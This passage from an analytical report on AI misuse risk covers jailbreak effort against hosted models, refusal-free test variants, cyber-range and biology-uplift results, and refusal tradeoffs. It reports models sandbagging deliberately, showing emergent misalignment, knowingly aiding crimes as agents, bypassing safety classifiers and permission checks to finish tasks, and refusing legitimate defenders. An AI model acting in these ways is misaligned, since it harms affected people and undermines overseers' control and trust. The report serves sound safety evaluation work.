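The table's implications depend on how much dangerous knowledge is acceptable. If the limit is 60%, o1 and GPT-4o are over it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are under it and might be safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80%, all four models are under it, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are mainly a concern for its successors.

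With only 39 requests, a rate of 10–15% is four to six answers, a difference too small to rank the three models that refused most. GPT-4o's rate, about 20 answers, is clearly higher. Multiple-choice questions are also a limited measure of danger, since a model may recognise a correct answer without being able to guide someone through a task. All four models are now well behind the best ones, so the comparison is useful as an example of the method but not as evidence about current risk.

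A developer might object that one good result is enough, either that the variant can't do serious harm or that the refusals hold. Bowen and colleagues reply that a developer needs both results to decide what to work on next. For a single release, the objection is fairly strong if the variant can't do serious harm. It is weaker if the developer has tested only the refusals, because the developer then doesn't know how bad it would be if they failed.

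### Why the gap grows with the model

FAR.AI measured the safety gap more directly in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. It tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Because the models' weights are open, the researchers could alter them without needing a developer to supply a variant. They removed each model's safeguards in two ways and compared the altered copies with the original, using the same chemistry questions as Bowen and colleagues. They also checked the quality of the altered models' writing, since a model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense is of little use.

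The larger models answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and they kept this knowledge after losing their safeguards. The originals tended to refuse the dangerous open-ended requests, while the altered copies mostly complied. FAR.AI multiplied accuracy by compliance to get a measure it called "effective dangerous capabilities". For the altered models, this measure rose considerably with size, as did their gap with the originals.

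It would be easy to conclude that larger models have worse refusals, but the gap can widen without that. If removing the safeguards leaves a model's knowledge unchanged, then:

safety gap = accuracy × (compliance without safeguards − compliance with them)

Suppose a small model and a large model both comply with 10% of dangerous requests as released and 90% after being altered to refuse less. If the small model's answers are accurate 40% of the time and the large model's 70%, the alteration increases the share of requests answered accurately by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the small model and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for the large one. The increase is bigger for the large model because its answers are more accurate, although both models refuse equally often.

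The measure may even understate the growth. On questions with four options, random guessing gets about 25% right. If we count only the part of each score above chance and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, the two accuracies become 0.2 and 0.6, and the gaps become 0.16 and 0.48. The large model's gap is then three times the small model's, rather than less than twice.

The results are also old, since Meta released the models in 2024. FAR.AI used small sets of questions and only two methods of removing refusals, so a more determined effort might have found larger gaps. The general pattern probably still holds, because it depends only on larger models knowing more and on people still being able to remove their refusals.

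### Refusals that survive

A tester may believe that a model's safeguards are off when it still refuses many requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes an example from August, when OpenAI was offering vetted defenders two options under its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gave them GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity safeguards, and Daybreak Red gave them a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a test of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, ordinary Sol responded to 1.5%, the Daybreak Blue version to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%.

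It is much more likely that Sol's training made it refuse than that it couldn't do the work, though someone who knew only that the system-level safeguards were off might have read the 2% as a lack of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber may also be more skilled, but that would hardly explain why it responded to nearly everything when Sol responded to almost nothing. On the exploit test described earlier, however, Daybreak Blue raised Sol's score from 5% to 90%, so removing the same layer had almost no effect on one set of requests and a huge effect on another. A report that a model's "safeguards were off" should therefore specify which safeguards, and how often the model still refused.

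Even a model trained to be helpful-only may refuse. Researchers who examined several such models in 2026 found that the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Refusals by hosted models also limited some measurements in two outside assessments of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the nonprofit SaferAI.

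Occasional refusals can greatly lower a model's score on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model has an independent 5% chance of refusing at each one, it will get through all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20), even if it has the skill to complete them. A tester who reads the logs can spot the refusals and restart the model, but one who looks only at the final score will greatly underestimate the model's ability. A high score from a variant that sometimes refuses is therefore still good evidence of ability, but a low score is not good evidence that the ability is missing.

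### What else changes when a model stops refusing

Training a model never to refuse can also change its other behavior. The tests of the Claude variants also covered two altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Three of the five models showed some emergent misalignment, which means that harmful attitudes had spread to subjects outside the training. One of the Qwen variants suggested crimes to users and wished for world domination. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, usually wishing for fewer restrictions so that it could help people more. Most of the five models also agreed with users who described delusions.

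The most worrying result for measuring dangerous abilities was about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and dismissed it, while the helpful-only version reasoned that its goal mattered more than correct answers. This may seldom affect a score, because most capability tests don't give the model a reason to do badly, but it is still an awkward flaw in a model used mainly to show testers what it can do.

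The researchers didn't know how the developers had trained the models, so they couldn't tell what had caused these problems. To find out, they trained three models of their own to comply with harmful requests, and many of the same problems appeared. Models they trained on the same amount of harmless material did not become seriously misaligned, so the training to comply was probably responsible.

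Additional training on a written description of how a well-behaved helpful-only model should act partly fixed this. The models given this training were less misaligned and less likely to express regret after giving harmful help, but they still agreed with users' delusions. Those that received the most extensive version also sandbagged more, occasionally even when nobody had given them a goal.

A variant that rarely disagrees with its user may also be a poor choice for an uplift study. A beginner in a laboratory needs to hear when a plan won't work. If the variant goes along with the plan, the beginner fails, and the study underestimates how much a model that pointed out the flaw could have helped.

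### Testers who don't try hard enough

Removing refusals doesn't help much if the testers then use the model badly. Meta reported low scores for its models on some cybersecurity tests. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the model before it. These cases are from 2025 or earlier, but testers could make the same mistake with newer models.

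A model's score also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Google DeepMind first scored one of its models at about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Which score better reflects misuse risk depends on whether a misuser would know when an attempt had worked. A hacker can see whether an attack got into a computer, and can keep trying until one does. If a model succeeds one time in ten, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.9^20). A beginner who gets 20 different sets of laboratory instructions may not know which one is right. The best of many attempts is therefore a reasonable estimate of the worst case for many cyberattacks, but it may be too high for biology.

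### A network with nobody defending it

The UK AI Security Institute tests models' hacking abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. This range has stronger security than the small company network in the institute's earlier range, and the designers didn't deliberately plant a way in. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and gave them no human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

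GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Surviving refusals can't have lowered the Astra models' success rates, since no completed run failed. They may have lowered Sol's if the institute's version still had refusals trained into its weights, as the Daybreak Blue version did. The institute noticed occasional refusals when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, so it would probably have noticed frequent ones from Sol. Still, a count of Sol's refusals would make it easier to judge how much of the improvement from Sol to Astra was in skill.

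Twelve successes out of 12 also leave some uncertainty, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. And all the runs were on one network, Zero Energy, so they are much better evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat that network than that it can beat others with similar security.

The test probably overstates how often such an attack would succeed against a real company. Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The AI Security Institute had already acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

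Defenders might greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attack takes 40 steps and a security team has an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping each one. An attacker who would always succeed on an undefended network would succeed only 13% of the time (0.95^40). However, an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can try many. At $50 an attempt, each success would cost about $390 on average, which is still very cheap. So a test without defenders can greatly overstate the danger to any one well-defended company while overstating the total harm much less.

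Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives another reason to think defenders matter. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's individual network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection, up from 51%. A range that doesn't penalise an attacker for setting off alerts gives little weight to evasion, the only one of the three skills that hardly improved.

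The institute warns that its results do not reflect how the models perform in their public versions, which have safeguards on. The results are evidence of the abilities that refusals and other safeguards have to withhold. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. That is sensible even if the safeguards are good, because other developers may soon have models with the same abilities and weaker safeguards.

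### Beginners in a biology laboratory

A cyber range can test an AI model working alone, but in biology a person has to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI helped beginners do that work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They were given five separate tasks, using harmless materials, that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them worked with only the internet, while 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

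Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of people reaching an intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

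The models in the trial could probably refuse. Hong and colleagues describe them as the companies' current frontier systems, not as helpful-only variants. They report that the models' safety classifiers were off, but that wouldn't remove refusals trained into the weights. Refusals probably don't explain much of the result, because the tasks were harmless and the main problems were that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials and that participants had trouble getting accurate answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the trial didn't test refusal-free models and shouldn't be cited as if it did.

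The study could also have missed an important effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An increase of that size could matter a great deal in a weapons programme.

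The participants were also less dangerous than some users could be. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". It is reasonable evidence that typical beginners got limited help from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show what a well-prepared group could do with a current model that never refused.

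### When a variant would be a fair guide to the worst case

Developers can run some checks before they rely on a refusal-free variant. It should refuse almost none of the test requests. It should do at least as well as the released model on similar harmless tasks, as Bowen and colleagues expect wherever neither model refuses. No jailbroken copy of the released model should do better than the variant on the dangerous tasks. If a second team spends several times as much effort on the variant, its score should barely rise. Adversarial fine-tuning is a stricter check because it is also meant to increase the model's dangerous skills.

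A variant could pass all these checks and still give too low an estimate if outsiders later think of something that none of the testers tried. The most convincing evidence would be a record of developers correctly predicting the highest score outsiders could reach. Before releasing each open-weight model, a developer would record the best score it could get from a variant. Independent researchers would then spend a year looking for the best score anyone could get from an altered copy, using new tasks of the same difficulty. Assessors could reasonably treat a variant's score as close to the worst case if, over, say, ten models, outsiders rarely beat the recorded scores by more than a small margin. Scores that outsiders often beat easily would be only a minimum.

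This would show that the variants give a fair estimate of ability, but estimating harm would take further tests. For cyberattacks, the institute could run Zero Energy again with a security team defending it, and check whether the variants that did best on the undefended network still did best. For biology, researchers could repeat the novice trial with a helpful-only variant and people who had learned to use it well. They would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. If the variants with higher test scores also helped people more in such trials, a variant's score would be a much better guide to how much harm its refusals need to prevent.

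## How well refusal holds while the developer keeps the weights

Tests of refusal-free variants help an assessor judge how much harm a model's safeguards need to prevent. Testers have to attack the released model to find out how much harm the safeguards actually prevent. By 2026, skilled testers needed hours or days to get past the safeguards on the best-protected hosted models, whereas some earlier models had taken minutes. Classifiers seem to account for more of this increase than refusals do, at least at Anthropic, which in June released one model as two products with different safeguards.

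### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing, up to models released in October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. Once jailbroken, the systems answered prohibited questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

The effort required did increase. The institute tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. An expert got past the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Still, seven hours is one working day, which would hardly slow a skilled team with months to work.

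The improvement was also uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Testers usually found systems easier to jailbreak outside biology, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the differences mostly reflect how much work each developer puts into its defences. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so an assessor can't assume that a more capable successor will be harder to jailbreak.

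Most of the newer figures concern cybersecurity. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, but a configuration problem prevented it from checking OpenAI's final fix. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. On biology, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that no major chatbot had fully resisted Cisco's attacks, which succeeded up to 88% of the time.

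### One model, two products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted organisations. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they flag a request, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

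Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5 and gave it first to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. It also planned to offer selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. It keeps usage records for all these versions for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

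In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because it didn't yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release. Two months later, Anthropic made a slightly more capable model available to anyone, after adding safeguards but without making the model itself less dangerous.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 indicates how much capability the safeguards withhold. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's usual defences absent. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. When the classifiers catch a request from a member of the public, Opus 4.8 handles it instead, so on this task the safeguards cut the success rate tenfold. They matter much less for reproducing a known flaw from a description, which Mythos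 5 managed 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%.

All of this depends on the classifiers detecting misuse. They flagged 407 of 410 runs on another set of exploit tasks, although nobody was trying to evade detection. Flagging a run took an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 had often done some of the work before it was blocked.

### What the refusals contribute

Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 and therefore the same trained refusals, so Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 roughly show what those refusals achieve without the classifiers. On the Firefox task, the model produced a working exploit in nearly nine trials out of ten, so the refusals achieved very little. Their weakness may be partly deliberate, because organisations that defend software sometimes need a model that will write exploits. Mythos 5 may also have treated the test as legitimate research.

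On more ordinary harmful requests, almost all the protection came from the refusals. Anthropic tested both products on requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09% of them, and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, to 96.94%. The classifiers made no measurable difference, presumably because Anthropic had built them for a few specialised subjects. These results are weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the test used single requests rather than sustained attacks.

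The next version of the model did slightly worse on the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model alone gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time, the lowest rate of the five recent Claude models compared. On Anthropic's consumer website, where the company gives the model standing written instructions, the rate was 99.53%. The instructions cut the share of harmful responses from about 5.3% to 0.5% without any change to the weights.

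Customers who build their own products on Fable 5.1 don't automatically get those instructions. An assessor who quoted only the website's figure would understate the failure rate in those products by a factor of about eleven. But the failures were often fairly mild. In many of them, the model declined a request about illegal drugs but then gave detailed advice on reducing the harm, and Anthropic graded these answers strictly.

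OpenAI appears to build more of its cyber protection into the weights than Anthropic does. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which measured refusals separately from classifiers. That figure isn't comparable with the Firefox result, because OpenAI used requests that its policies prohibit and Anthropic was measuring skill. But if the cyber classifiers failed at both companies, Anthropic's model would probably be more willing than OpenAI's to write an exploit. An assessor should therefore be more ready to count refusals as cyber protection at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

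### Attacks on Fable 5 and its successor

Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute access to the model's final cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, the institute had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete attack. These were interim results, and the institute warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreaking took.

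Anthropic also ran a contest with the security company Gray Swan. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task but no universal one. This result is less reassuring because attempts averaged only about 36 seconds, if both figures are right, and contestants couldn't use highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The institute's specialists seem to have come closer to a universal jailbreak in a few days than the public did in 1,000 hours, so the number of hours means little without knowing who the attackers were.

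An automated attacker had neither of those handicaps. Anthropic tested whether it could get several models to complete short hacking tasks that earlier Claude models could do. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and only 5% with Fable 5. Better classifiers probably explain most of the improvement. The contestants also attacked Opus 4.8, with the same trained refusals but with Fable-like classifiers added, and almost none of them got past it. But people and an automated attacker may fail for different reasons, so this comparison is only suggestive.

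Hired testers at Trajectory Labs had slightly more success. They used a single jailbreak strategy to get Opus 4.8, again behind Fable-like safeguards, to exploit a Firefox flaw. They had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.

Before Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible successes, but Anthropic judged one to be permitted work. Only four of the other ten produced a working exploit, and each time a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well on their own, though it did not present this as a test result. If it is right, these partial successes added little danger.

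| Target | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, biology | UK AI Security Institute | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| System released six months later, biology | UK AI Security Institute | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | UK AI Security Institute | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, single cyber questions | UK AI Security Institute | A few hours | Answers to prohibited questions |
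| Fable 5, cyber agent tasks | UK AI Security Institute | About two more days | Some steps of an attack |
| Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |

This table supports the claim that experts now need much more than ten minutes to defeat the best-protected services. It can't reliably be used to calculate a rate of improvement, because the subjects, the testers and the standard of success all differ.

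### The June order

Three days after the launch, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls meant to protect national security. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

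Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the US government issued its order partly because of doubts about Fable 5's safeguards, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past them. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not made public the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, added that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

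The order also covered Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards Anthropic had already lifted. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards therefore doesn't fully explain the order, though the government may have treated the two as one model.

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the safeguards failed but a misuser would have gained almost nothing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

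Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. It reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

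By September, Anthropic had also changed what it allowed. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code, so some of what counted as a bypass in June may now be permitted. A model can appear more robust after a change like this even if its refusals and classifiers are no harder to defeat.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion. An assessor would learn more about the danger from such a grade than from a refusal rate, which counts a trivial answer and a serious one as the same failure.

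### When the model acts instead of answering

In a chat, a model usually reads a request and decides whether to answer it. A model working as an agent may take dozens of steps, such as opening files and using programs, and the harmful purpose may become clear only partway through. A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions may still carry out the equivalent actions.

In a report released in February 2026, Anthropic found this problem in Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quotes its finding that both models "showed elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in certain tests where they operated a computer. Anthropic said they sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. That suggests the models recognised the harm and carried on anyway, so teaching them to recognise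 it better might not have been enough. The quoted findings give no rate, so they don't show how common the weakness was.

Other results described earlier fit this pattern. Grok 4 complied with harmful requests much more often on AgentHarm than in xAI's own tests, and an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost nothing in SecureBio's agent test on DNA screening. But no developer or tester gave either model the same requests both as queries and as agent tasks, so some of the difference may come from the choice of requests.

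Later Claude models don't seem to have become worse at refusing malicious requests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. However, it accepted users' unproven claims of permission somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, and falsely claiming permission is an obvious tactic for a hacker.

Classifiers can partly make up for weak refusals in agents. Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers mainly on long agent tasks because those would allow the most widespread abuse. This may be why the UK AI Security Institute got answers to single questions well before it got even part of an attack. A long task also gives a classifier more to examine than a single question.

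An agent can also work around its own safeguards. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model had bypassed safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. They are too rare to matter much for misuse today, but an assessor shouldn't assume that an agent will never bypass its safeguards.

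### Stolen weights and fine-tuning services

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so anyone who stole one would have both. The thief could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers and cheaply remove its refusals, though writing exploits might not require removing them.

Refusals can't prevent theft of the weights, so developers have to rely on security. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI isolated its internal systems more strictly and encrypted the saved copies of the model.

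Theft of the weights accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk as other safeguards improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted model's safeguards let through 10% of the harm it could otherwise add, and that each year there is a 2% chance that someone steals the weights and every would-be misuser gets a copy. The expected share of harm is then 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 1, or about 12%, compared with 10% without theft. If the safeguards let through only 1%, the same chance of theft raises the total to about 3%, two-thirds of it from theft. This probably overstates the danger, because a thief might keep the model to themselves. But a developer that makes its safeguards ten times better will still reduce risk by much less than a factor of ten unless it also improves its security.

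Customers can also weaken a hosted model's refusals without stealing the weights if the developer offers fine-tuning. The developer trains a private copy of the model on the customer's examples and hosts it. This training may weaken the refusals even if the customer only wanted a better assistant for an ordinary job. The UK AI Security Institute warns that fine-tuning services may introduce further weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

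Letting a customer fine-tune a private copy of the model is still less dangerous than theft, because the developer can check the customer's examples, test the copy's refusals before anyone uses it, keep the classifiers running and delete the copy if something goes wrong. But a refusal rate measured on the standard model doesn't apply to the private copy. If the developer hasn't tested refusals after fine-tuning, an assessor should give refusals no credit for those customers and count only the safeguards outside the weights.

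Criminals could also take over a Mythos 5 customer's account, which would be much easier than stealing the weights. Anthropic could close the account once it noticed, which is one reason to keep records of how people use the model.

### Measurements that would change the credit

Anthropic's automated attacker completes 5% of tasks against Fable 5 when both refusals and classifiers are in place. To measure how much the refusals contribute, Anthropic could run the attacker twice more, first against Mythos 5 and then, as suggested earlier for other models, against a helpful-only variant behind the same classifiers.

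Suppose the attacker completed 80% of the tasks with Mythos 5 when the classifiers were off, and 5% on the hosted service, where they were on. The 80% result would make the refusals look almost useless, but the second test could still change that conclusion. If the attacker completed 20% of the tasks with the helpful-only variant behind the same classifiers, refusals would be stopping three-quarters of the attacks that got past the classifiers, and would deserve substantial credit. If the attacker completed only 5% with that variant, refusals would be adding nothing to the hosted service, at least against this attacker.

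Testers could judge refusals in agents by presenting each harmful project both as a question and as a task to carry out. If a model refused 95% of the questions and 90% of the tasks, an assessor could reasonably use evidence from chat when estimating the risk from agents. If it refused only 40% of the tasks, the assessor should use the chat results only to estimate the risk from chat.

The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak would be more informative if one outside team attacked each new model with the same goals, tools and budget. The team should also choose its own requests, since a developer can improve its results by changing what it counts as harmful. Refusals would deserve more credit if the time needed kept rising from one model to the next with the classifiers off. They would deserve less if the time fell, or if automated attackers could find in an hour a jailbreak that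 took the experts a week.

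## Whether a model can tell a harmful request from a legitimate one

A model has to guess a user's purpose before it can decide whether to refuse, and the request may not reveal that purpose, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. Security staff ask for much the same help as hackers, and vaccine researchers ask for much the same help as people who want to make a virus more dangerous. In 2026, models and their safeguards wrongly allowed some requests and wrongly blocked others. Claude helped scientists whose work worried Anthropic, and hosted models refused to help a company respond to a break-in.

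### What a request reveals about its purpose

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for exactly the same actions but with different opening remarks. All three models refused one request and complied with the other. The researchers, most of them from the security company Irregular, think nobody can reliably work out a user's true purpose from the request alone.

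A model can't check what users say about their purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students wrote while defending computer networks in a national competition, so all of the requests were legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, with vague answers counted as refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others.

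Students who mentioned their authorisation may also have been asking for riskier things. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from the refused requests and resubmitted them, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the claims themselves made the models more likely to refuse. But retrying only the refused requests could not have raised the rate, and models sometimes answer a request they refused the first time, so the true effect is probably smaller. The highest refusal rate, 50%, was for requests that combined a claim of authorisation with words such as "exploit", but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

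A model has some reason to distrust a user's claim to be authorised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of every 10,000 requests come from misusers, and that all ten misusers claim to be authorised but only 20% of honest users do. Then 2,008 requests include the claim, and about one in 200 of those comes from a misuser, compared with one in 1,000 overall. The claim should make the model a little more suspicious, but nearly everyone who makes it is honest.

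Someone with a harmful project can also divide it into parts that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who built tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the work over smaller sessions.

In another of Anthropic's cases, no single exchange revealed the harm. A company advertised its dating service as fully human, but across more than 20 apps Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in almost all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but carried on anyway, so better recognition would not have been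 enough.

Even a truthful user may be wrong about the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

### Helping the wrong person and refusing the right one

A safeguard can err by helping a misuser or by refusing a legitimate user. Reducing one error usually increases the other, because harmful and legitimate requests look alike. If a safeguard gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a cut-off, lowering the cut-off stops more misusers but also more legitimate users whose requests look suspicious. The table shows invented results for 100,000 requests, of which 100 come from misusers.

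| Setting | Misusers' requests answered | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 30 | 10,000 |
| Strict | 5 | 50,000 |

The strict setting stops 55 more harmful requests than the loose one, but it also refuses 49,000 more legitimate requests, or about 890 for each harmful request stopped. If each wrongful refusal costs the user $20 in lost time, stopping one harmful request costs about $18,000. That would be well worth spending to prevent a biological attack, but too much to prevent a small fraud.

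For similar reasons, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5. In August 2026 it released a retrained classifier that sends about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 can now answer far more everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. The classifier still blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet use the model for their research.

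A better classifier can block fewer honest requests while also missing fewer harmful ones. But Anthropic could also have cut the number of blocked requests by raising the cut-off for blocking, and the 85% figure doesn't show which happened. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish how often it missed such research. No classifier can distinguish between two people who send it the same words unless it has other information about them.

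### Five biology cases

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. It said the users were working scientists, and it did not claim that they meant harm. It banned the accounts it found and withheld the users' names, institutions and countries.

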